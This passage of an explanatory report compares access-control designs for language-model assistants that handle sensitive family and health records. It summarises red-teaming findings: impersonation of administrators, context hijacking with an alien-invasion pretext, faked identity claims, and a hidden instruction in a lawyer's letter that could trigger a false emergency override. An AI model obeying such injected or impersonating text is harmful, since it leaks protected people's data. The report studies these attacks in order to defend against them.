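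Li and colleagues compared their method with Permissioned LLMs, which had no explicit way to refuse. When an adapter is off, the model still answers, but without the restricted knowledge. A clerk who asked for the mother's address might get an invented one, which protects the mother but could mislead the clerk.

Chain-of-Authorization makes models less accurate on permitted requests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no access control, accuracy was 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the models answered from supplied documents and 3 to 10 points lower on a broad test of academic knowledge.

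In another experiment, the researchers inserted a false "mismatch" into the written steps for requests that the model should have granted. Refusals rose from 0 to 100 percent, which is good evidence that the written decision controls the answer. It also suggests that a mistaken "match" would release restricted text.

The method handles text that mixes restricted and ordinary records poorly. Li and colleagues' formal rule requires the user's labels to cover every label on the question, the retrieved text and any tools. If retrieval has put the address into the context window, the model should therefore refuse an ordinary team member who asks for a summary, even though the ordinary notes would have been enough for a good answer.

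### Changing the model's internal activations

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that activations for the same question form separate clusters depending on the asker's permissions. Their method uses these clusters and needs no fine-tuning.

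They first run sample questions for each department through the model and average the activations, which gives each department an "anchor". When a user asks something, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor of the user's own department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activations h to

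h + α(own anchor − h) − β × sum of (other anchor − h)

where the other anchors belong to departments the user has no permission for. With the researchers' settings of α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, this is a strong pull toward the user's own department and a slight push away from the others.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B on 11,000 synthetic questions about a company with five departments. With training, the rate of restricted terms in the answers was 0.5 to 0.9 percent, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 percent when the researchers wrote the access rules into the prompt. Attackers who impersonated other roles succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 31 percent. Answers took 10 to 25 percent longer than with no access control. Gemma's answers also met users' legitimate needs less often than with rules in the prompt, while the other two models did about as well or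 slightly better.

Counting restricted terms misses indirect disclosure, such as a mention of the children's new school. The cousin would also have the same anchor as everyone else on the team.

Sun and colleagues' method, Permit, works on individual fields within a record, so it comes closest to solving the mixed-text problem. They compare a model's activations with and without a stated permission and find that most of the difference lies along a small number of directions. They then train a table R that reduces the activations h to a short list z = Rh, covering only those directions. For each permission they train a small table W and a list b, and the software replaces h with

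h + α × Rᵀ(Wz + b − z)

where Rᵀ converts the change back to full length and α sets its strength. A weak setting leaves leaks, and a very strong one also removes information the user is allowed to have.

The researchers tested this on MedicalSys, a collection of about 16,000 health-care documents. It covers four roles (clinicians, accountants, logistics staff and personnel managers), each with four permission levels that determine which fields the user may see. In the table below, leakage is the share of answers that disclosed something restricted. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how completely and accurately the answers give the permitted facts.

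| Control | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B | F1, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Access rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| Permit | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

This is a strong result because the restricted text was in the context window and the models still gave most of the permitted facts. Permit also added less than half a second per answer.

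When attackers told the Llama model to act as if they were administrators, leakage rose to 1.0 percent with Permit, compared with 14.0 percent with rules in the prompt. One percent is still a lot for a secret address, because someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting it if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't, so this is only a rough guide. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present Permit as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement.

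### When restrictions change every day

Separate weights would suit a hospital that wanted one adapter for clinical notes, another for finance and perhaps a third for substance-use records. Each group contains plenty of text for training an adapter, and records seldom move between groups.

The mother's file is a much worse fit. An adapter trained on every family's ordinary notes would also have learned from hers, so the cousin couldn't use it safely. To block the cousin from this family alone, the council would have to train a separate adapter on this family's notes. The address and the psychologist's note each have a different list of permitted readers, so they would need two more adapters, each trained on almost no data.

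A council with 2,000 files that each had a different list of readers would need at least 2,000 adapters. A worker with twenty families' files would need twenty adapters, but mixing just two can undo the benefit. Union avoids mixing, but few workers share exactly the same families, so the council would need roughly one adapter per worker and would have to retrain adapters whenever a manager reassigned a case.

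With one adapter per group of records, it is easy to remove access from a worker who leaves a case, because the software stops switching on that adapter from the worker's next request. Restricting a file that used to be open is harder, because the shared adapter has already been trained on it. Fleshman and colleagues' design requires retraining only that adapter, but this is still a training run. In Jayaraman and colleagues' tests, a single pass through the data took from a few minutes to a couple of hours on eight high-end processors, and they made five passes. The council would have to retrain the adapter every time someone like the mother moved to a secret address, while a filter would need only an updated permission.

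In reply to the objection about scale, supporters can point to *AC-LoRA*, which describes a system that selects adapters by both permission and similarity to the question, so a worker with twenty families might need only one or two at a time. Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, go further by storing what a model learns from each document in a separate small module. The software can include or exclude any document for a single request, so restricting a file would require no retraining. They report strong results on a benchmark for removing knowledge from models. If this also works on case files, it would answer most of that objection, though an address copied into an ordinary note would still be in that note's module.

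AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes building switchable modules into a model during its original training. Its example is virology knowledge that only a vetted laboratory can use. Virology is a broad and stable subject, so the example doesn't carry over to individual case files.

With Chain-of-Authorization, the model reads the permission labels with each request, so the council can change them without retraining. One of Li and colleagues' datasets had 1,234 document labels and only 1,252 training questions. With about one question per label, the model probably learned to compare labels in general rather than memorizing each one, so the method could plausibly work for newly restricted files.

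But if every passage already has a correct label, ordinary software can compare the labels without error and keep the restricted passages away from the model. Training is more useful for mixed notes that nobody has labeled paragraph by paragraph. A council could filter out whole documents first and then use a method like Permit on the mixed notes that remain. Staff would get more of the text they are entitled to, but the model would occasionally leak restricted text. That risk might be acceptable for a passing mention of an appointment, but the council should withhold the whole note if it contains the mother's address.

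## The case for judging each flow of information by its setting

Filtering and training both depend on who is asking. But much casework involves passing information to people who never log in. For example, a social worker may write to a school, a nurse may brief a care home, or a clerk may email a landlord. The sender may be entitled to know something the recipient should never receive. Supporters of contextual integrity therefore want an assistant to consider who will receive the information as well as who asked for it.

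### What makes a flow appropriate

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. A street camera or a shopper card may record nothing secret and enter no private place, so it violates no privacy under theories that protect only secrets and private places. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that each setting has its own norms about information and that surveillance violates privacy when it breaks them. Some norms cover which facts belong in a setting, and others cover how facts may move. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that breaking either kind violates privacy.

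Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, which Internet2 excerpts at length, describes a flow of information by five parameters:

- the data subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves

Whether information should be shared depends partly on the roles of the people involved. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer, even though the information is the same.

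Need is one of several transmission principles. The book also lists confidentiality, consent, notice, entitlement and compulsion. A flow can therefore satisfy need-to-know and still be wrong. Suppose a colleague covers the mother's case during a holiday and needs her address to make a visit, but the mother gave it on the condition that only two named workers would have it. Need and confidentiality conflict here, so the council should ask the mother whether the colleague may have the address.

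To test a practice, an analyst describes the flow of information and compares it with the established norms of the setting. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, give three possible outcomes. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it departs from one, there may have been a breach. If no norm covers the flow, there is a gap, which they call a lacuna. In the last two cases, the analyst then considers who gains and who is harmed, then principles such as autonomy and justice, and then the purposes of the setting.

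Assistants are likely to create many situations with no established norm, because they make possible flows of information that people never had time for before. For example, it is hard to say what the norm is for a nightly summary of 2,000 families' files.

### A norm in symbols

A program can't check a flow against a norm until somebody has written the norm precisely. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a group that included Nissenbaum, did this in temporal logic, which can refer to earlier and later events. A positive norm describes messages that people may send. A negative norm sets a condition that a message must meet. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the two combine. A message is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it:

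(P₁ or P₂ or …) and N₁ and N₂ and …

HIPAA contains both sorts. Its permission to disclose records for treatment is a positive norm, and its authorization rule for psychotherapy notes is a negative one. Without its exceptions, a simplified version of the negative norm looks like this:

send(p, r, m) ∧ inrole(p, health body) ∧ contains(m, q, psychotherapy notes) → earlier(send(q, p, authorization))

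Here p is the sender, r the recipient, m the message and q the patient. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "then". The formula means that if a health body sends anyone a message containing a patient's psychotherapy notes, that patient must already have sent the body an authorization. An exception adds an alternative after the arrow. For example, the therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment without an authorization.

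Researchers in this program encoded the whole HIPAA privacy rule, along with an American financial privacy law, so the approach can handle real legislation. Software has more trouble determining whether each condition in a law is met. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, but that suspicion may exist only in a doctor's mind. A hospital that lists an unconscious patient in its directory must later offer the patient a chance to object, so nobody can tell at the time of listing whether the hospital will comply. Judging the purpose of a disclosure often takes a human too. Datta and colleagues conclude that access control alone can't enforce such rules and that organizations also need audits.

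### Permissions and norms compared

A role rule is much simpler. It has the form

permit(role, record, action)

and software can check it the moment someone tries to open the record. It doesn't mention why the person wants the record or who will receive the information next. As Barth and colleagues point out, their norms differ from role-based access control by covering whom the information is about, how it travels, and what the people involved have done or must do later.

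The difference matters when a named worker asks the assistant to write to the children's new school and explain why they missed two weeks. The worker is allowed to read the address, so the assistant retrieves it with the rest of the file. It writes that the family has been settling in at the new house and includes the street and number, and the worker skims the letter and sends it.

| Parameter | The worker reads the address | The letter gives the school the address |
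|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The mother | The mother |
| Sender | The council's case system | The named worker |
| Recipient | The named worker | The school office |
| Type of information | Secret home address | Secret home address |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to reach and protect the family | To explain an absence, without the mother's consent |

Every permission check passed, and the access log will show a worker opening an allocated file. But the letter breaches a negative norm, which bars sharing the address beyond the two named workers unless the mother has agreed, and she hasn't. A positive norm only lets the council tell a school why a child was absent. The address is now in a school office, where staff may not know that it is secret. If the partner is also the children's parent and asks the school for copies of its letters, the office might hand them over.

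Supporters of filtering could reply that the software should treat the school as a second reader. Under Wutschitz and colleagues' rule for shared answers, the model could use only records that both the worker and the school may open. But the school can't open anything on the council's system, so the letter would be blank. To get a useful letter, somebody has to set norms for which facts about a family the council may tell a school.

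Norms can also cover the case of the partner's cousin. People have several roles at once, so a norm can bar information about the mother from going to any relative of the partner, whatever that relative's job. The software would still need a record of the relationship, which a council could take from staff declarations like Camden's.

### A separate step that chooses what to pass on

The theory leads to a design in which the software decides what a recipient should get before any model writes to that recipient. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design for personal assistants that hold a user's details and deal with outsiders, for example to book a restaurant. The restaurant should get a name and phone number, and perhaps an allergy, but not the rest of the user's medical history.

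An ordinary assistant has the whole profile in its context window while it talks to the outsider. This makes it vulnerable to what the researchers call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation that seems to justify disclosure. In one example, the outsider asks for the user's information to save the Earth from an alien invasion. An assistant built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94 percent of private data without such an attack, but a single message of this kind cut that share to 45 percent.

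AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. After the user states the task, a model called the minimizer uses the task, the profile and a short privacy directive, such as "share information that can help with the task", to select the fields that the outsider may receive. A second model, which has only those fields, then talks to the outsider. Any request from the outsider to change the task must go back to the user. Under the same attack, this design protected 97 percent of the private data.

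Like filtering, the design withholds data from the second model, so even a better-worded attack on that model couldn't extract an address it wasn't given. The minimizer may still choose the wrong fields. The tests used invented profiles and conversations with one question and one answer, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to casework.

For the letter to the school, the minimizer would read the file and pass on the children's names, the dates of the absence and the worker's phone number. A council should put this step after the permission filter, not in place of it. The minimizer can then only remove material, so its mistakes can't show a worker a record the worker isn't allowed to open. It could still pass a fact to the wrong recipient or leave out something the recipient needs.

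Case files are harder to minimize than the profiles in these tests. Bagdasarian and colleagues stored each profile as a list of labeled facts, while in a mixed visit note the minimizer would have to pick out the useful sentences and leave out the address. Their design also protects the minimizer by keeping the outsider's messages away from it, but a case file may already contain letters and emails from outsiders, including the partner's lawyer, and one of those messages could contain hidden instructions for the model reading the file.

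*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version for assistants that carry out a series of tasks. Before acting, the assistant writes a plan and traces where each piece of information came from and why the user has it. It then estimates what the recipient already knows and could work out from the message. This could catch a letter that omits the address but mentions the only bus that stops outside the house. The assistant sends a reduced version, blocks the message or asks the user. On the researchers' own benchmark, the method raised the share of task sequences without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points.

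Asking the user for confirmation let the assistant complete more of its permitted tasks, but it also gave the user more decisions to make. A social worker who gets ten requests a day will probably read them, but one who gets a hundred may start approving them without reading and could approve a request that discloses the address.

### Disputed norms and old habits

People often disagree about what the norm is. A head teacher may want the address in case a child doesn't arrive one morning, while the social worker thinks a caller could trick the school office into revealing it. Both want to keep the children safe, so appealing to the purpose of the setting won't settle the argument.

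There is some evidence that people agree more often than this example suggests. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, used language models to create workplace scenarios and sorted the information in each into items the recipient needed and items the recipient shouldn't get. Human annotators agreed with the labels 82.5 to 95 percent of the time. But a model had already looked for unclear items and rewritten them. That removed many of the cases people would argue about, so agreement in real casework is probably lower.

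Another objection is that a theory based on established norms will protect bad ones. Nissenbaum raises this herself and calls the theory, as first stated, "inherently conservative". In the 2010 book, she replies that established norms deserve only a presumption in their favor, which a morally better practice can overcome. Her example is doctors' duty to report certain diseases to public health officials, which breaks absolute confidentiality but seems acceptable because it supports the values of health care itself.

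A council could apply this test to a tool like North Yorkshire's map of the people around a child. If workers had previously seen only their own families' connections, the council would flag the map as a new flow. Because the map could protect some families and expose others, a reasonable compromise would be to allow it but hide protected people from everyone except their named workers. This compromise doesn't follow automatically from contextual integrity, and another council could weigh the same facts differently. But the theory directs attention to who will see each link, which a simple permission for the tool does not.

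Norms also change, and software may keep enforcing the old ones. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* describes early work on formal models of this change. Its example is a classroom discussion board whose privacy rules no longer fit after online courses change how people teach. To deal with this, a council needs someone to review the rules regularly and the authority to change them, but it doesn't need a formal model.

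### When relevance stands in for a norm

Some specialists in the theory object that work on language models borrows its vocabulary but leaves out most of its content. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) compared nine such works, including AirGapAgent, with four tenets of the theory: privacy means appropriate flow, appropriate flows follow the norms of a social setting, a description of a flow needs all five parameters, and an ethical evaluation must test whether the norms are legitimate.

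They judged that only one of the nine works adopted even the first tenet. The others measured something else, such as leaks of sensitive data, breaches of regulations or failure to share as little as possible. AirGapAgent, for example, counts information as private if the task doesn't call for it. It also uses "context" to mean the task at hand, whereas Nissenbaum uses it to mean a part of social life, such as education, with its own roles and purposes. Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge the simplification, calling the definition of privacy norms an open problem and leaving a thorough analysis of those norms to future work.

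The same problem exists outside AI. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) write that studies of how people use computers often identify appropriate flows but rarely use the full framework to evaluate them.

In casework, a fact can be relevant to a task and still be wrong to share. If the school sends a registration form with a box for the home address, a minimizer that selects by relevance will include the address because it is needed to complete the form. A minimizer can also leave out something it should share. If a court has barred the partner from collecting the children, but the worker asks only for a letter about absences, the minimizer will omit the court order even though the school urgently needs to know about it. Contextual integrity aims for appropriate sharing, which sometimes means sharing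 more than a minimizer would.

Fu and colleagues take a similar shortcut by using the task the sender assigns as the transmission principle. A careless request could then be enough to justify sharing information. If a worker types "send the school all the family's details", the task calls for the address, but the mother's condition on sharing it hasn't changed.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that these departures from the theory don't make the earlier work obsolete. The two-model design can still work despite their criticism, because a council could give the minimizer actual norms and tell it to follow them even when the task seems to require something else.

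### Who writes the norms

Somebody would have to supply those norms. The law is an obvious source, and researchers have shown by encoding HIPAA that they can turn a large body of it into logic. But what is legal isn't always appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that photographing a stranger on a train may be lawful and still violate the person's privacy. A law may also be too general to help, such as one that requires a council to share only what is necessary without saying whether a school needs a particular family's address.

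Rules could also come from asking people what they expect. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2016) proposed translating users' expectations into rules in Datalog, a programming language based on logic. A survey could show what most parents expect a school to know, but most parents aren't hiding from a violent partner, so the mother's own conditions should override the survey's result.

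Developers could also leave the decision to the model. Staab and colleagues argue that no predefined rule or norm can fit every combination of circumstances, and Bagdasarian and colleagues reject fixed tables of private and shareable facts because they can't keep up with new kinds of data and new situations. These arguments are convincing for a personal assistant that may deal with any business about any subject, but less so for a family-services team, which writes mostly to schools, doctors, courts, police and landlords.

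Ten kinds of recipient and ten types of information would make 100 combinations, few enough for experienced staff to review by hand. Many would need conditions, and some letters wouldn't fit the table, so the minimizer would still have to use judgment. But the council could write firm rules for the facts most likely to get someone hurt. For the mother's address, an ordinary program could search every outgoing letter for the street name and hold any letter that contains it until a named worker confirms that the mother has agreed to share it. The program would miss a description of the house or the bus stop outside it, so a worker would still have to read each letter before sending it.

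## The case for emergency override followed by review

Filters and written norms both require someone to decide in advance who may know what. Supporters of emergency overrides think nobody can do this well enough for a hospital.

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency department. A restricted note from a psychiatric clinic lists a drug the patient takes that reacts dangerously with the usual sedative. The doctor on shift has never met the patient, so the access rules don't let the doctor see the note. The patient could die if the software withholds the note, whereas opening it would let one more doctor learn about a psychiatric prescription.

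The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that clinicians need to be able to bypass strict access rules because care is often too unpredictable to fit them, and that in a crisis the availability of information matters more than privacy. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian study of access to patient records, draws on this work to contrast medicine with other safety-critical fields. When it is unclear whether access should be allowed, software for railway signals or nuclear plants refuses it, while health care allows it.

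Hystad also reports a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 26.5 percent said that a lack of access had kept them from doing tasks. This suggests that access rules often miss legitimate needs, though the survey didn't measure harm to patients.

Emergency overrides can help protect privacy. Hospitals in Norway, Sweden and Finland gave staff broad everyday access because care is unpredictable. If staff can override restrictions in an emergency, a hospital can set stricter rules the rest of the time.

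### How break-the-glass works

The name "break-glass" compares a locked record to an emergency tool behind glass, such as a fire extinguisher. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from industry associations in the United States, Europe and Japan, used it for the narrower problem of letting operators into a medical system when the normal login fails. That helps someone the software can't recognize, whereas the doctor in the emergency department can log in but lacks permission to open the record.

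Motta argued in 2003 that an emergency should override permissions. In *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (2006), Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues designed such an override for a university hospital in Porto. They wanted to combine "maximum freedom" of access with "maximum responsibility" for using it. They had noticed that staff could already do something similar with paper files by walking into the records room and reading whatever was there. Nobody would know unless a colleague saw them and became suspicious.

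A typical override has six steps:

1. **Warning.** A worker asks for a record, and the software finds that this person has no permission. It says so, and warns that it will record what the worker does next.
2. **Reason.** The worker goes back or confirms and gives a reason. The Porto software freezes until the worker chooses. Many Norwegian systems also ask for the worker's password again.
3. **Opening.** The software opens the record for a limited time. Under Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, the instructions for one supplier's software, access lasts until the professional next logs out.
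4. **Log entry.** HL7's *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, a standard for health-record software, requires the entry to include the organization, the system, the event, the date and time, the network location and the reason. It must also name the user, if known.
5. **Notice.** The Porto design notifies the worker's superior. Patients Know Best reports to the organization's privacy officer and emails the patient, if the patient is registered.
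6. **Review.** Somebody checks whether the reason justified the access. Norway's code for information security in health care requires hospitals to follow up every emergency override as a deviation, although Ferreira and colleagues worried that managers might get too many notices to check them.

The warning alone deters some people. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes a later override for genetic reports at the same Porto hospital, where 46 percent of attempts by doctors without permission ended at the warning. But logging can also deter people who should read a record. In the Norwegian survey, 5.1 percent of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would log it.

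Role-based access control normally gives one of two answers, grant or deny. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third:

decision(role, record, action) = grant, deny or break the glass

An organization can therefore offer an override for some requests and make other refusals final.

### Access that follows from a decision to provide care

Norway has tried to reduce the need for overrides by tying access to decisions about a patient's care. Its standard for electronic patient records has included this approach since 2001, and Hystad describes how it worked as of 2014.

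In the standard's example, a surgeon operates on a patient, decides the patient should return for a check-up in a year, and records this decision and the information the check-up will require. A year later, another doctor in the surgical department sees the patient and selects the check-up as the reason for opening the record. The software shows the doctor the relevant information and logs the access. If the patient has required consent for part of the record, the doctor must contact the person in charge of the record, who considers the need for access and, if necessary, asks the patient.

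This is closer to need-to-know than a role alone, because access depends on a particular task. But clinicians sometimes need access when there is no recorded decision to justify it. DIPS, the largest supplier of record software to Norwegian hospitals, therefore provides two other ways to get it. With "green-light" access, a clinician picks a reason from a list, such as a call from the patient or a consultation in another department. With "blue-light" access, which is for emergencies, the clinician types a reason and gets most of the patient's medical data. Each hospital can decide which types of document blue-light access opens, including psychiatric ones.

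The success of the approach depends on how well the software fits the way people work. Sørlandet Hospital introduced the approach in 2012 but found that the software couldn't follow every user's care processes. Staff also found frequent exceptions cumbersome, so the hospital gave them wider access than it had wanted. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, had already found that exceptions in one hospital's logs were too common to be considered exceptional.

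### When the patient is a coworker

Many hospital employees get their own care where they work, so their colleagues may be able to look them up. Some organizations require an override to open the record of any employee or employee's close relative. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, argued against this blanket rule in *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary* (2025). ("EHR" stands for electronic health record.)

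The AMA argues that HIPAA requires reasonable steps to limit access but doesn't require an override step for every employee's record. The extra validation also takes clinicians' time whenever they treat a coworker, though the AMA doesn't estimate how much. It would turn the override on only for employees who ask. It also considers overrides useful when outsiders, such as another organization's emergency department, open restricted records.

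People who fear snooping can reply that the blanket rule exists for a good reason. Henry (2025) acknowledges in *Myth or fact?*, an article from the AMA's own news service, that the override can protect employees from curious coworkers. In the Norwegian survey, 17.6 percent of respondents admitted having read patients' records without a professional reason at least once. In another survey that Hystad reports, 13.6 percent of 264 health workers at Oslo University Hospital admitted the same. These surveys covered patients in general, but people are probably at least as curious about a colleague as about a stranger. Also, protection on request helps only employees who know they can ask and don't mind drawing attention to themselves.

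A hospital could largely address both concerns by exempting clinicians who are treating the patient. *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) describes a large US health-care provider that does this. Its clinicians don't need the override if they belong to the patient's care team, have seen the patient in the past 30 days or have an appointment with the patient in the next 30. If a hospital applied these exemptions to employees' records, the warning would appear mostly to people with no current connection to the patient.

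### Releasing only what the emergency requires

An override can open much more of a record than the emergency calls for. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, March 2026) proposes an override that releases only the relevant parts.

The clinician logs in, identifies the patient biometrically and connects devices that measure, for example, heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. Fixed rules turn these readings into a set S of emergencies, such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. An approved table E then links each emergency to the tags on relevant parts of the patient's history. The software may release episodes of care with any tag in the set

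L = {tag l : (s, l) is in E for at least one emergency s in S}

A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed digital token. The token names the clinician, the patient and the permitted tags, and it expires after a set time. The software uses the token to fetch the matching episodes and logs the token's use. The patient's consent settings don't affect L, so a restriction can't block records marked as relevant in the table.

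Muslim and Grégoire tested the method on synthetic records and six kinds of emergency. With 500 items in the record, the software released between 7 percent (for low blood sugar) and 22 percent (for trauma), and with 1,000 items, between 4.5 and 14.6 percent. These figures measure how much the software withheld, but not whether a doctor would have needed any of it. Withholding a vital item because somebody had tagged it wrongly would have improved them.

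The method would suit the unconscious patient, but many emergencies in social care produce no unusual body readings. A council could adapt it by linking types of emergency call to types of record. For example, a report of an intruder could unlock a family's address but not a psychologist's note. Muslim and Grégoire didn't test this kind of adaptation. The council would also have to decide who could confirm that the report was genuine.

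### The night duty worker

The mother in the invented case phones the council's emergency line at two in the morning. She says her former partner is outside, and then the call cuts off. The duty worker has to tell the police where to go, but only the two named workers can see her address, and neither is answering the phone.

Camden avoids this problem by letting its emergency duty team keep access to restricted files. That is fast, but it also lets duty workers read protected addresses on nights when there is no emergency. With an override, a council could end that standing access and still get the police to the house.

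The published designs assume that a person will read the opened record. They don't cover an assistant that reads it first, so the advice here about assistants is inferred from them and untested.

The simplest choice would be to keep the override out of the assistant. The duty worker needs one line of text, the address, and can open it directly in the case system. An assistant would be more useful if the worker had to search years of notes for a relative who could take the children tonight. But even if a council builds no override into its assistant, an assistant that inherits the worker's permissions may gain access to the address as soon as the worker opens it in the case system, without anyone having decided that it should.

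The sources only partly specify who may trigger an override. ONC, the US office that sets certification rules for health software, requires certified products to give an identified set of users access during an emergency. It lets each organization choose those users, subject to the law, and doesn't limit emergencies to threats to life. At the Porto hospital, a user's profile specifies whether that person may override the restriction on genetic reports. Tasali and colleagues would also prohibit any override for some items. For example, at the US provider they studied, primary-care doctors can't override the restriction on records of patients at a federally funded substance-abuse clinic.

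The council could offer the override to duty workers who are on shift and have an open emergency call about this family. The call would work like a recorded decision in Norway. The partner's cousin should have no override, even when on duty. Most people without permission have no wish to harm the mother, and the prospect of review may be enough to deter them from looking. But the council blocked the cousin because the cousin might tell the partner where she lives, and a later review couldn't undo that disclosure.

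The model should not be able to trigger the override or write the reason. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in a letter from the partner's lawyer could cause the model to report a false emergency, and the reviewer would have nobody to question. The case system should show the warning in its own window and have the worker confirm there. The log should name both the worker and the assistant. HL7's standard requires the user's name only if the system knows it, so an entry made through a service account might meet the standard without naming any person.

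An article of the EU's health-data regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, allows health professionals to open restricted data when necessary to protect the patient's vital interests. The system must log the access in a form that the patient can easily find and understand. But the regulation also forbids revealing that a restriction exists, so an assistant would have to offer the override for every patient. Offering it only when the assistant found a restricted record would reveal the restriction.

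Existing systems differ on whether an override should open one note or the whole file. Tasali and colleagues report that health-record systems usually open one record at a time. They propose opening everything about the patient instead, because repeated requests slow clinicians down and create more events to audit. Opening the whole file makes sense when a doctor doesn't yet know what is wrong with the patient. The doctor will also probably read only a few pages of it.

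An assistant could load the whole file, including the psychologist's note, into its context window within seconds. The duty worker's override should therefore add only the address to what the model may read. In the notation used for filtering, the override adds one record to R(D, u), and the filter still keeps out everything else. If the worker then needs to find a relative for the children, a second confirmation could open the relevant notes.

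Systems also end access in different ways. Muslim and Grégoire's token expires at a set time, and the US provider requires a new override every seven days for high-profile patients. Tasali and colleagues prefer to let the clinician end the session, because a timer could cut off access during an emergency. But a tired duty worker may forget to end it. A reasonable compromise would be for an assistant to let the worker end access at any time, otherwise ask after, say, thirty minutes whether they still need it, and end access by the end of the shift.

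When access ends, the software must also clear the address from the open conversation, including the assistant's answers, and from its memory and temporary files. The council's protected log can keep what the reviewer needs. If the worker asks the assistant to write up the night's events for the team, the draft should leave the address out.

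## Do models apply access rules correctly when told them?

A language model can enforce restrictions only if it follows the access rules written into its prompt, and people who prefer filtering doubt that it will. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by giving models the rules and the asker's role, sending thousands of requests and counting the mistakes. The best models followed the rules most of the time, but every model made some errors.

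The newest models in these tests date from 2025. A model that a council could buy in December 2026 would probably do better, but there are no scores yet to show by how much.

### One simple rule

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) introduced the term "sensitivity awareness". A model is sensitivity-aware if it gives information to people entitled to it, refuses everyone else, makes nothing up and keeps to the format its developer set.

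One test of this used an invented company with 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained the record of the employee in question, five other employees' records and a short set of rules. Under the rules, only the employee, their supervisor and human resources staff could see an employee's data. The model had to reply with just the requested fact, such as a salary, or with a fixed refusal sentence, so a program could grade nearly every answer. Each model got 10,500 questions.

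Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues later ran the test on newer but mostly small models, using a new set of invented employees (*Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, 2026). The table gives results from both studies.

| Model | Year of study | Authorized requests answered | Unauthorized requests refused | Faked identities refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2025 | 98% | 24% | 45% |
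| GPT-4o | 2025 | 84% | 58% | 45% |
| Grok-2 | 2025 | 96% | 65% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2026 | 99% | 17% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2026 | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2026 | 96% | 15% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 2026 | 97% | 57% | 34% |

Llama 3.3 gave the data to nearly everyone, so it scores very well when only authorized requests are counted. Some failures in the fourth column are badly formatted refusals, but almost all of Llama 3.3's were disclosures, since formatting and factual errors made up only 0.2 percent of its answers.

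The last column is less worrying than it looks. In these requests, the user typed something like "I am" followed by another employee's name, in a style that imitated the developer's instructions. A case system already records who has logged in, so a developer shouldn't rely on the model to identify the user. Still, a model that drops a rule because of a few exclamation marks may also drop it when a user tells a more believable story.

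Fine-tuning made Qwen3 8B much more careful, but its score on a broad reasoning test fell from 77 to 68 percent. The share of legitimate supervisor requests it answered also fell slightly, from 92 to 89 percent.

### A second model as a checker

Many questions about records can be answered from tables. An assistant can translate such a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and run the query. Access errors are then easy to identify by checking whether the query reads a forbidden column.

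Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, added access rules to two public collections of databases and questions, Spider and BIRD. BIRD's databases are closer to those of a large organization. Each database got four roles: one that can read everything, one that can read only some of the tables, one that can read every table but only selected columns, and one that can read only a few harmless tables. A program labeled about 55,000 combinations of question and role as "permit" or "deny".

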